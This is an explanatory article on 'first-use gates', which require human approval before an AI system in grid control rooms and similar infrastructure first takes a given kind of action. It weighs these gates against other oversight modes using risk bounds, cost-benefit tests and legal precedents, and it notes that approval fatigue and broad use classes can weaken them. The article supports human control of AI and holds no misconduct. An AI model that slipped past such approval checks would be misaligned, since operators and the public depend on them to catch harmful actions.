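# Human approval before an AI system first acts in critical infrastructure

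## What a first-use gate is

A first-use gate is a control that keeps an AI system from taking its first action of a given kind until an authorised person has approved it. Suppose the control room of a high-voltage grid has an AI system that monitors for overloaded power lines and has so far only suggested which lines to switch or which customers to disconnect temporarily. A line fails, the line beside it becomes overloaded, and the system is ready for the first time to send a command to real equipment. With a gate in place, the command is not sent unless a named person reviews and approves it. If that person refuses or doesn't answer in time, the control room deals with the overload in some other way.

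An emergency-call centre could apply the same control to an AI system that is about to divert an ambulance from one patient to another. A dam operator could apply it to the first release of water that an AI system orders ahead of a flood.

### Dispatch

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. A transmission system operator or, in parts of the United States, an independent system operator keeps the two in balance. It tracks the balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which should stay at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. According to Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss operator, imbalances can occur when a forecast of weather or consumption is wrong, when a power plant changes its output at short notice, or when there are exceptional flows in the international grid. Operators then activate control energy, which is generation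 or consumption that suppliers have offered to change on request. One operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), handles about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

Giving these orders is called dispatch, and balancing is only part of it. Operators also have to keep every line within its limit. An overloaded line heats up, and if protective equipment disconnects it, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. So operators check whether the grid would survive the loss of any single element, a test that engineers call N-1. If it wouldn't, they can order power plants to raise or lower their output, which costs money. They can also open and close switches to reroute the current, which costs almost nothing but is hard to work out. The last resort is load shedding,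 which means disconnecting some customers on purpose to keep the rest supplied.

The time available to act varies widely. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes an evening study of the next day's flows at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, in which operators can wait about an hour for a computer to finish its search. A real-time overload typically leaves minutes, because metal takes time to heat. Some disturbances leave no time for a person to respond. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) reserves full automation for work such as balancing load within milliseconds, where people are physically too slow. A gate is no use for such work, because waiting for a person's approval would amount to not acting.

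### The gate and four other controls

The gate blocks the first action in a *use class*, a set of actions and conditions alike enough that experience with one is evidence about the others. Switching a line on a mild night might be in the same class as switching it on another mild night, but not in the same class as shedding load in a heatwave. While the AI system waits for approval, or if the approver refuses, a *fallback* applies, which can be manual control, conventional automation or no action at all. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* notes that grid operators already use such automation, in schemes that switch equipment to correct a problem.

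Approval covers only the approved action. Lifting the gate means ending the approval requirement for the whole use class. An operator may do this right after the first approved action or only after many, and can restore the gate later.

Testing before deployment uses cases that testers chose or recorded, while the system can do no harm. In one form, *shadow operation*, the AI system runs on live data and engineers record its proposals, but it cannot carry them out. Assessors use such work to draw up an *operating envelope*, the stated range of conditions and actions for which they have assessed the system. They also need a *safety case*, a structured argument, with its evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The gate comes later, during a real overload, when the approver can check whether current conditions lie inside the envelope. Those conditions may fall outside it.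 RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns of erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that the training data represent poorly, and testers who work from the same history will probably have missed such an emergency too.

The grid around the system also changes. In thousands of simulations of a working grid, RAND researchers found that overall performance began to decline as more of its operators acquired AI, because those without it struggled to understand the others' unexpected actions. An envelope set when neighbouring operators worked by hand could be wrong once those operators use AI.

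On the first day, requiring approval for every action looks the same as a first-use gate. Sharma and Pursiainen call this requirement human-in-the-loop control, meaning the system cannot proceed without a person's consent. They recommend it for restoring service and reconfiguring a network, where an error may do major harm. Human-in-the-loop control has no planned end, whereas a gate's designer has to say what evidence would be enough to lift it. One reason to want an end is that the approver may stop checking carefully after a long run of good proposals.

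Live monitoring with an override lets the system act while a supervisor watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen call this human-on-the-loop control and consider the distinction between it and human approval crucial. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead under an override but not under a gate. This matters in load shedding because customers have already lost power by the time a supervisor uses the override.

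A shutdown switch stops the system from acting at all, usually after someone has concluded that something is wrong. Unlike a gate, it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which actions count as new. It is also cruder, because using it halfway through a sequence of switching orders can leave the network in an unplanned arrangement. A control room would want a shutdown switch whether or not it has a gate.

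An operator can use all of these together. Sharma and Pursiainen expect a system to switch between their modes of oversight or run several at once for different functions. In their terms, a first-use gate is a rule for moving one use class from human approval to human supervision.

### Rare decisions and large losses

An AI system that makes thousands of small decisions a day needs different treatment from one that makes a dozen large ones a year. Nobody can review every small decision, but most mistakes do little harm, and within weeks there is a record of how the system performs. A person can review all of the large decisions in six hours a year, at half an hour each, but a dozen decisions a year provide little experience of how the system performs.

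Engineers who assess protective equipment count that experience in *demands*. A demand is one occasion that calls for the system to decide or act. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system acts wrongly on a given demand in a way the gate is meant to stop, such as shedding load in the wrong district. Displaying the right proposal clumsily would not count as a failure.

Suppose the true probability of a mistake on each demand is 1 in 10, which would be dreadful. A system with 12 independent demands a year would still have a 28 per cent chance of getting through its first year without a mistake (0.9 to the power of 12). A year without mistakes is therefore only weak evidence that the system is better than that. Collecting a thousand demands would take 83 years, and the supplier would have replaced the model and the grid would have changed long before then.

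Rare demands also tend to involve unfamiliar conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen say that an AI system without adequate rules for the conditions it faces may fail to act, revert to brittle routines, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Any of these could follow a long series of correct decisions on ordinary days.

A gate may not always be worthwhile. It takes staff time and causes delay, and a bad system that is rarely called on to act has few chances to do damage. The choice depends on whether the damage a gate is expected to prevent outweighs the staff time and delay.

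### What AI does in control rooms now

Most of the AI that grid operators describe either forecasts or advises. In August 2025 ERCOT had machine-learning tools that forecast the charge left in the grid's batteries and the consumption of large flexible loads, from two hours to a week ahead. It was developing another to trace the causes of odd market prices. ERCOT mentions emergency decisions only as a future possibility. It suggests that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could recommend load shedding to an operator, who would give the order. ERCOT says AI adoption has been slow partly because it is hard to interpret and explain what the models do.

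Reports from American utilities a year later are similar. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists forecasting demand and ranking maintenance work as current uses. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. That is an obstacle to giving such a system any power to act, and it would also hinder an approver.

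The documented system most similar to the one in the opening case is GridOptions, which TenneT developed for its own control room. It looks for ways to relieve congestion, meaning flows above what the lines can safely carry, by changing how lines connect inside nine substations in one part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. For each time step of the next day, the software calculates the flows under every permitted arrangement, then repeats the calculation for the loss of each single element. It narrows the workable arrangements down to some 20 to 30 strategies, each of which is a timetable for the whole day. The strategies strike different balances between lighter loading and less switching, and the operator compares them and chooses one.

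Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies can often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. But they found that computing a new set of strategies every day could keep users waiting too long, and that it can overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can apply it. So the first deployment used a fixed shortlist, updated perhaps once a month, after the team had evaluated the new strategies with the operators. This is something like a first-use gate, since people have to review a new strategy before it becomes available in the control room.

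In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. Viebahn of TenneT co-wrote the paper, so this is partly TenneT's description of its own work. The first version is also AI only in a loose sense, because it uses search and optimisation, with machine learning planned as a way to speed it up. But Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that operators generally have little automated help of any kind, and that they explore remedies by hand and test them in simulation.

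Other operators' accounts agree with this. NESO, the British system operator, found tools for optimising switching partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. It found evidence of savings of up to $100 million but judged the technology to be at an early stage. According to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, such tools will become a daily part of running a grid, again as decision support, because manual methods work poorly once two or three switching actions are combined. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) describes an analysis platform that makes TenneT's standard security studies at least ten times faster.

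Swissgrid has gone further than any of these. Its Optimizer Autopilot decides how much control energy the Swiss grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. The tool began as decision support, but at first control room staff hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to help increase its use. The teams involved then met and decided simply to try automation, and they brought the automatic version into operation between January and May 2025. Operators now monitor the results regularly but do not approve the activations.

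A first-use gate would probably have added little at Swissgrid after the first few days. Balancing is routine work, so a record builds up fast, and a poor choice among the offers mostly costs money. Neither is true of the opening case, but the change there could be as fast as it was at Swissgrid, where the system went from advising to acting within months.

AI with direct control is easier to find outside the control room. RAND studied AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings and AI that shifts consumption to cheaper hours, both of which are starting to be used. It also reports that grid operators have begun to use AI to isolate faults, which may involve acting as well as advising.

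It is hard to tell how rare direct control is, because most of the evidence is what operators choose to publish. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to describe every use of AI in their operations. The commission probably did not already have such a list.

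Research is moving towards the rare, high-stakes decisions. Several of the 278 projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 target grid operations, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a plan at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to test AI tools that could help operators decide, for instance, how to shut off power during wildfires. These tools would still assist a human operator, but the decisions are like those in the opening case.

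### An example with numbers

The numbers that follow are invented. An AI system in a transmission control room meets 12 demands a year, each an overload that may require shedding load or switching lines. A wrong action costs $50 million. After studying the safety case, assessors are 80 per cent confident that the system's probability of failure on demand is at most 1 in 100,000, and certain that it is at most 1 in 10.

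Those two bounds differ by a factor of ten thousand. The system would take a wrong action about once in 8,300 years at 1 in 100,000, and more than once a year at 1 in 10. The assessors leave a 20 per cent chance that the true figure lies between the bounds, and they are not willing to say where. It could be 1 in 50,000, which is hardly worse than they hoped, or close to 1 in 10. Whether approval is a good use of the approver's time depends largely on where one assumes the figure would fall within that range.

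## Deciding whether a gate is worth its cost

A cautious assessor can assume the worst case in that range. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) does this for new aircraft, reactors and other systems whose makers claim very low failure rates. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly a safety assessment can go wrong. The method gives an upper limit on the chance that a system fails the next time it has to act, and this limit is highest before the first action.

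### Why the first action looks riskiest

The calculation needs three numbers. The safety case claims a failure probability, qL. The assessor has some confidence, pL, that the claim is true. If the claim is false, the assessor is still sure that the failure probability is no higher than some worse figure, qH. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

This result is derived by finding the beliefs that would make the system look worst. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of the possible failure probabilities, weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in each. Many sets of beliefs fit the same three numbers, but the average is highest when all the confidence falls exactly on qL, the worst value the claim allows, and all the doubt falls on qH. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based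 Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives this derivation for the case where qH is 1, meaning that a system whose claim is false might fail every time. Starting from the least favourable belief and updating it as evidence comes in is called *conservative Bayesian inference*.

In Bishop and colleagues' worked example, the makers claim one failure in a billion demands. The assessor is 99 per cent confident in the claim and sure that the true figure is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The first term is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion. The second is 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 100,000. The second term is ten thousand times larger, so the limit is about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. If the makers claimed one failure in a trillion instead, and the assessor's confidence stayed at 99 per cent, the limit would hardly change. Raising the confidence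 to 99.9 per cent would cut the limit by a factor of ten.

For the AI system in the grid control room, the sum is 0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is about 2 per cent. A wrong action costs $50 million, so the expected loss on the first action is up to $1 million. Only $400 of that comes from the case where the safety claim is true. If the supplier improved the claim from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the expected loss would therefore fall by less than $400. Evidence that raised the assessors' confidence from 80 to 90 per cent would reduce it by about $500,000.

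The system has the same faults on its first action as on its tenth, so it is equally dangerous both times. The first action is riskier only in the assessor's estimate, because there is no record yet to make the worst case less believable. Each correct action lowers the upper limit of that estimate, but at 12 demands a year the limit falls slowly. The uncertainty returns when the system enters a new use class.

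Published estimates give some idea of how much doubt is reasonable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same split between sound and flawed arguments to global catastrophes. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The paper also cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests something like a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance of error in the safety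 assessment for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

The 20 per cent in the grid example is higher than any of these figures, none of which comes from AI or power grids. Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Until someone does that for AI in control rooms, the doubt has to be estimated by judgement.

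### The cost test

A gate can't save the whole $1 million, because the approver will miss some wrong proposals. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong proposals that the approver stops. Here it is 70 per cent, but a real operator would have to measure it in exercises.

The gate also costs something each time. While the approver reads the proposal, the line keeps heating, and the control room may have to pay power plants to relieve it or accept a larger action later. In the example this delay costs $0.2 million on average. The approver will also sometimes refuse an action that would have been right, which costs another $0.1 million on average. The approver's half hour of work is too cheap to matter. So a gate pays if

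failure probability × catch rate × loss > cost of delay + cost of wrong refusals

The left side is 0.02 × 0.7 × $50 million, or $0.7 million. The right side is $0.3 million. With these numbers, the gate is worth $0.4 million on the first action, so the operator should spend at most that much on building a gate for a single use.

The operator can also calculate the *break-even failure probability*, the chance of a wrong action above which the gate is worth its cost. This is the cost of the gate divided by the catch rate times the loss, which here is $0.3 million divided by $35 million, or about 0.86 per cent (about 1 in 117). If a wrong action would cost $500 million, the break-even probability falls to about 0.086 per cent, or roughly 1 in 1,200.

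In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) apply this test to measures against hijacking. They multiply the probability of a successful attack by the loss it would cause and by the share of the risk that a measure removes, then subtract the measure's cost. Because nobody knows the probability of an attack, they calculate the probability at which each measure breaks even. A second barrier in front of the cockpit door is worth its cost if the chance of an otherwise successful attack is above 0.5 per cent a year, while the air marshal service would need to face more than two such attacks a year to justify its cost. A reader can therefore reject the air marshals without a precise estimate of how likely an attack is.

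The following table changes one input of the grid example at a time.

| Change | Failure probability | Gate saves | Gate costs | Net | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $0.70m | $0.30m | +$0.40m | 0.86% |
| Claim of 1 in 10 million, same confidence | 2% | $0.70m | $0.30m | +$0.40m | 0.86% |
| Confidence of 95%, not 80% | 0.5% | $0.18m | $0.30m | −$0.12m | 0.86% |
| Worst case of 1 in 100, not 1 in 10 | 0.2% | $0.07m | $0.30m | −$0.23m | 0.86% |
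| Catch rate of 30%, not 70% | 2% | $0.30m | $0.30m | 0 | 2% |
| Delay cost of $0.6m, not $0.2m | 2% | $0.70m | $0.70m | 0 | 2% |
| Loss of $500m, not $50m | 2% | $7.00m | $0.30m | +$6.70m | 0.086% |

If the potential loss is $50 million, the gate is no longer worth its cost once the assessors are more than about 91 per cent confident in the safety claim, or once they can rule out a risk higher than about 1 in 23. A good testing programme could plausibly achieve either. If the potential loss is $500 million, the gate is still worth its cost in all these cases.

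### The same test in negligence law

American negligence law has a similar test, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had left 21 hours earlier, and the Second Circuit had to decide whether his absence was the barge owner's fault. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take those precautions is liable if B is less than P × L.

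Hand's formula leaves out the catch rate, but he accounted for it when he divided the damages. Other workers had retied the barge's lines badly, and he saw no reason to think they would have listened to the attendant, so the owner bore none of the damage from the collision. The owner did have to bear a share of the damage from the sinking, because an attendant on board would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, which could have kept the barge afloat. A grid operator can likewise ask which wrong actions an approver would actually have stopped.

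The ruling also limits the burden. Hand wrote that the barge must not be the attendant's prison. The court required him aboard only during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour, and left open whether anyone had to be there at night. An operator could likewise require approval only when a wrong action would do the most harm.

In an earlier mooring case, the Second Circuit (1937) held that a slight probability of the vessel breaking loose was enough for liability, because moving it to another berth would have cost so little. The vessel had lain safely in its berth for a month, but the court refused to judge the probability by that alone. Similarly, a few months without incident are not enough to judge how likely a new AI system is to fail.

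Under British safety law, since a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling, someone responsible for a risk can reject a practicable precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for "gross", but its rules of thumb for the ratio of cost to benefit start from factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the factor should rise with the size and frequency of the possible harm. In the grid example, a factor of 3 lowers the break-even from 0.86 to 0.29 per cent, and a factor of 10 lowers it to 0.086 per cent. These factors apply to health and safety, so an operator would have to separate the danger to people from purely commercial losses.

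An operator shouldn't treat the cost test as a legal defence. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that courts seldom mention such a test, almost never decide by it, and look instead to the rights and relationships of the parties. By his count, Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions and applied it in none. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, add that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the one modern legal economists attribute to him. HSE also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for leaving out a precaution.

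### Guessed inputs

Hand came to doubt that anyone could put numbers into his formula. In *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand (1949) wrote that statistics for the probability of an accident are never available and that the possible injuries vary too much to estimate. He called attempts to quantify these factors illusory, useful at most for showing which factor decides a given case.

The grid example is open to this criticism because the 20 per cent, the 1 in 10 and the 70 per cent are all judgements, and multiplying them doesn't make them more reliable. But the operator still has to choose, because leaving out the gate is also a decision about the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to argue about risk in public, makes this point about AI and the Challenger space shuttle. Engineers who warned against the Challenger launch had no large statistical trials to support them either. The paper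 argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have to work with them when doing nothing is one of the options.

The table does roughly what Hand thought the formula could still do. It shows that the inputs that matter are the assessors' doubt, the worst case, the catch rate and the loss, and that the exact failure rate in the safety claim hardly matters. HSE asks for the same exercise, which it calls sensitivity analysis, especially from anyone who uses a cost-benefit analysis to argue that a precaution isn't worth taking.

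Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, warns that break-even figures make hard problems look easy. Officials who can't estimate a risk may be just as bad at putting bounds on it. He lists disasters that agencies failed to anticipate, such as deep-water oil blowouts and a tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns. Groupthink and optimism lead people to dismiss unlikely but terrible outcomes too early. If the assessors in the grid example were wrong to rule out a system that always fails in some unfamiliar emergency, qH would be 1 and the expected loss on the first action could be $10 million.

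Farber also describes the mistake of asking only whether a system is more likely than not to be safe enough. In the grid example, someone who did this would conclude that the system didn't need a gate, because the assessors think the safety claim is probably true and the claimed failure probability is far below the break-even of 0.86 per cent. But almost all of the expected loss comes from the 20 per cent chance that the claim is false.

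### The worst case is not an estimate

Two per cent is the highest failure probability consistent with what the assessors said, not the probability they expect. This objection is harder to answer, because the result can change if the assessors say a little more.

If they spread their 20 per cent of doubt evenly over all the values between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, the average failure probability is about 1 per cent. The gate then saves $0.35 million, slightly more than its $0.3 million cost. If they instead think each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, so that a figure between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the average falls to about 0.22 per cent. The gate then saves less than $0.08 million and isn't worth its cost.

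Bishop and colleagues, who invented the method, concede much of this. They wrote in 2011 that the result is too conservative for practical use without operating experience to go with it. With qH at 1, an expert who wanted to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe upper figure would need 99.91 per cent confidence that the true value was below 1 in 10,000, which few people could honestly claim.

Ord and colleagues answer a related objection, that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. When the claimed probability is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt will almost always raise the estimate. The safety claim of 1 in 100,000 is therefore too low to use as it stands, though this doesn't show that 2 per cent is right.

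The limit is most useful for ruling a gate out. If the gate would cost more than it saves even at the worst failure probability, it isn't justified on expected cost. Otherwise, the operator should compare the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary gate wastes at most $0.3 million on the first action. Leaving out a necessary one forgoes at most $0.4 million in net savings when the loss is $50 million, so the choice is close and better evidence could reasonably settle it either way. When the loss is $500 million, leaving out the gate could forgo $6.7 million. Even under the tenfold-step assumption, the gate would then save about $0.76 million, more than twice its cost.

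### Aversion to catastrophe

A 2 per cent chance of losing $50 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million. Many people would pay more than $1 million to avoid it, and so might a company that couldn't survive the loss. Stewart and Mueller reply that governments and large corporations can absorb big losses, and that governments therefore normally decide on expected values. That may hold for a national grid operator facing a loss of $50 million, but it is less convincing for a small utility, or for a blackout in which people die.

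An operator can allow for this without giving up the test. It can multiply the benefit by a factor, as HSE does, or add a separate limit on the chance of a very large loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses such a limit for software agents that act on stored information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the loss from holding back and the probability of serious harm is below a fixed limit. A grid operator who set that limit at 1 in 1,000 for losses of $50 million or more would require approval here whatever it cost, since the assessors cannot rule out a probability of 2 per cent.

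Both changes make a gate easier to justify, but someone could take them too far. With a claimed loss of $50 billion, the break-even probability falls below 1 in 100,000, and the gate would be worth its cost even if the safety claim were true. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses this problem as Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough threat seems to rule out every action if tiny probabilities count. A gate is much less restrictive than a ban because the action can still go ahead once the approver agrees. But whoever puts the loss at $50 billion should have to justify that figure as carefully as the supplier justifies the failure rate.

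### When the alternative is worse than the AI

The calculation so far assumes that stopping a wrong action saves the whole $50 million, which is true only if the fallback works. If the approver refuses and nobody does anything, the overload may spread. A tired operator who takes over in the middle of a storm may shed load in the wrong district too.

Suppose the operator on duty mishandles 5 per cent of such overloads, at the same $50 million each, and the approver refuses one good proposal in 25. The wrong refusals then cost 0.04 × 0.05 × $50 million, which is the $0.1 million in the example. The average cost per demand would be $2.5 million if the operator handled every overload, up to $1 million if the AI system acted alone, and at most about $0.64 million with a gate, including the delay. On these numbers the AI system does better than the operator, even though the comparison uses a worst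 case for the AI system and an ordinary estimate for the operator. That is a reason not to ban the AI system, but it is not an argument against the gate, which lets 24 out of 25 good proposals through.

If the operator mishandled 20 per cent of overloads, the gate would lose money. The saving would shrink to $0.56 million because human mistakes would replace some of the mistakes that the approver had stopped. Wrong refusals would cost $0.4 million, and the delay would bring the total cost to $0.6 million. So before building a gate, an operator needs a realistic estimate of how well the control room copes without the AI system, under the conditions in which the AI system would act.

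### Where a gate is not worth having

A gate is most clearly not worth its cost when mistakes are cheap. A gate that catches 70 per cent of mistakes and costs $0.3 million will cost more than it saves on any action whose failure would cost less than about $430,000, even if the AI system were wrong every time. Mistakes by Swissgrid's balancing software are probably this cheap, although delay would also cost less in that work. Actions too fast for a person to approve need other protection.

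A gate is also useless if the approver can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. Htin applies Hand's formula to human oversight in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, using the example of a hospital whose AI detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. Verifying the result would require the doctor to perceive something beyond human senses, so the burden of that precaution is practically infinite. In the grid example, an approver who could only guess would add delay and wrong refusals and would stop few mistakes except by luck. An operator in that position should improve the evidence the approver sees or keep the system from acting at all.

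Gates can also weaken each other. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex. If gates on a dozen trivial use classes cut the catch rate for load shedding from 70 to 30 per cent, they would eliminate the entire $0.4 million value of the load-shedding gate. An operator should include that loss in the cost of every minor gate.

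*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. If one error does not lead to others, the lowest-cost policy is to review every action when the harm exceeds the review cost and none when it is smaller. If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the harm of a single action is below the review cost. In one worked example, the harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is still to review about a fifth of the actions. A series of switching orders could behave like this because an early mistake changes the network on which every later order depends.

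## Defining what counts as a first use

The cost test puts a value on approving the first action in a use class, but someone still has to decide where each class begins and ends. Suppose the AI system in the grid control room has rerouted power fifty times without a mistake, while the operators have always shed load themselves. A system that made mistakes 1 time in 10 would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of such a run, so the record is good evidence that this one makes mistakes less often than that when rerouting. Then a line overloads, rerouting can't relieve it, and the system proposes to disconnect a district. The fifty reroutings provide almost no evidence of how well it chooses which customers can best go without power.

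Without a written rule, the supplier could count an action as the system's fifty-first while the operator counts the same action as its first. They need to agree on the count beforehand, because an overload usually leaves only minutes to decide.

### Dividing uses into classes

A definition of first use can start with the type of action, since grid operators already have a list. *Operational Security*, part of the European grid rules that Britain kept after leaving the EU, lists remedial actions that include changing the output of power plants, adjusting flows on direct-current links and shedding load manually. A single type of action may still be too broad to treat as one class. *System Defence Plan*, from the related emergency rules, allows manual disconnection to relieve an overload or low voltage, and also to cover a power shortage that outside help hasn't met. To relieve one line, an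 operator has to choose customers near it, but to cover a shortage, it has to spread the cuts over a whole region.

Classes should also reflect differences in equipment. Two substations with the same layout could share a class, but a different layout gives the system different switches to choose from. An operator should also separate actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Operators can usually undo a switching action within minutes. They can also reconnect customers, but they can't undo any harm the outage caused.

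Operating conditions are the hardest to divide because they vary continuously. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) offers one boundary by defining the grid's normal state partly through limits on voltage, power flow and frequency. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that the best action is often to do nothing when a grid is far from its limits, but that the quality of the decision is crucial near an overload. This is a reason to separate calm conditions from stressed ones, since a long record from calm hours may show mainly that the system can recognize when no action is needed.

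The 12 yearly demands in the running example could fall into four classes.

| Action | Equipment | Conditions | Harm from a wrong action | Can operators reverse it? | Demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute power | Substation switches | All other lines in service | Overload moves to another line | Usually, within minutes | 7 |
| Reroute power | Substation switches | Another line already out | Further lines may disconnect | Only if they act quickly | 3 |
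| Shed load | Circuit breakers supplying a district | Mild weather | Wrong district loses power | Power yes, harm no | 1 |
| Shed load | Circuit breakers supplying a district | Heatwave or storm | Wrong district loses power, with danger to life | Power yes, harm no | 1 |

To keep the example simple, a wrong action still costs $50 million in every class. A real operator would estimate a loss for each.

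### Classes that are too broad or too narrow

If the operator put all 12 demands into one class called "relieve an overload", the first would have an 83 per cent chance of being a rerouting. Someone would approve it, and if the operator then stopped requiring approval for that class, the system could later shed load for the first time without approval.

A broad class can also hide a weakness even when the system has plenty of experience within it. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, studied software that detects people in street scenes. The software detected about 65 per cent of people overall and about the same share on clear days, but only 5 of the 22 who appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Fog at those hours was so rare that it hardly affected the average.

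The opposite mistake is to divide too finely. If the operator split each of the four classes by 20 substations and four seasons, there would be 320 classes, and the average class would come up once in 27 years. Practically every action would be a first use. The operator would pay $0.3 million for the gate on each of the 12 demands a year, or $3.6 million in total, and no class would ever build a long enough record to justify lifting the gate.

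Two actions reasonably belong in the same class if the same fault would probably spoil both. A system that misjudges how current divides between parallel lines will do so in both winter and summer, so there is little benefit in treating rerouting in each season as a separate use. A system that ranks hospitals wrongly may shed load badly but still reroute power correctly, so load shedding and rerouting belong in separate classes. Two uses with very different losses also belong in separate classes, even if the same fault would affect both, because their break-even failure probabilities differ.

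Some demands will fall near a boundary between classes, such as an overload just before a storm arrives. It is safer to put them in the class with less experience. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog improved, although the software was no better in fog than before. Even a small share of misfiled results had a visible effect because there were so few real fog results.

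### Changes that make a familiar use new

An operator may stop requiring human approval for a class of uses and later find that its earlier experience no longer applies. The operator should require approval again after any of seven kinds of change.

- A new or retrained model. Retraining can change the system's response to conditions that it used to handle correctly, so the old record describes a different decision-maker, even if assessors later decide that part of it still counts.
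- Changed prompts or tools. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, report that many of the largest gains in the reliability of software agents come from changes to their memory, tools and control logic, with no change to the model. Similar changes could make a system less reliable.
- Wider authority. A system that could disconnect 20 megawatts and may now disconnect 200 can make a mistake ten times as large. It can also choose actions that its old limit ruled out.
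- A new network topology, meaning a new arrangement of lines, switches and substations. The same command can now send current along a different path.
- New sensors. The system learned to recognise an overload from the old readings, and a sensor with a different delay or scale can make an unfamiliar situation look routine.
- A condition outside the operating envelope. The assessors made no claim about it, so the safety case doesn't cover it.
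- Long disuse. The grid changes even if nobody rebuilds it. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, points to ageing cables, corroding connectors and decaying transformer insulation, whose effects add up slowly and often look like random noise.

An operator can also restore the gate after bad results, even when nothing has changed.

An AI system that stores its own experience can change without anyone deciding to change it. Zhou and colleagues warn that if a system turns past behaviour into reusable procedures too quickly, behaviour that suited one situation can become fixed. An operator can prevent this by freezing the system's memory between reviews or by treating each memory update as a changed tool.

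The effect of a new topology seems to depend on the size of the change. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of neural network to calculate power flows on test grids with 30, 57 and 118 connection points, then tested them on an unfamiliar grid with 500. Training on all three small grids worked about as well as training on the best single one, and neither matched training on the large grid. Adding random outages to the training data helped one kind of neural network but could make the other two worse.

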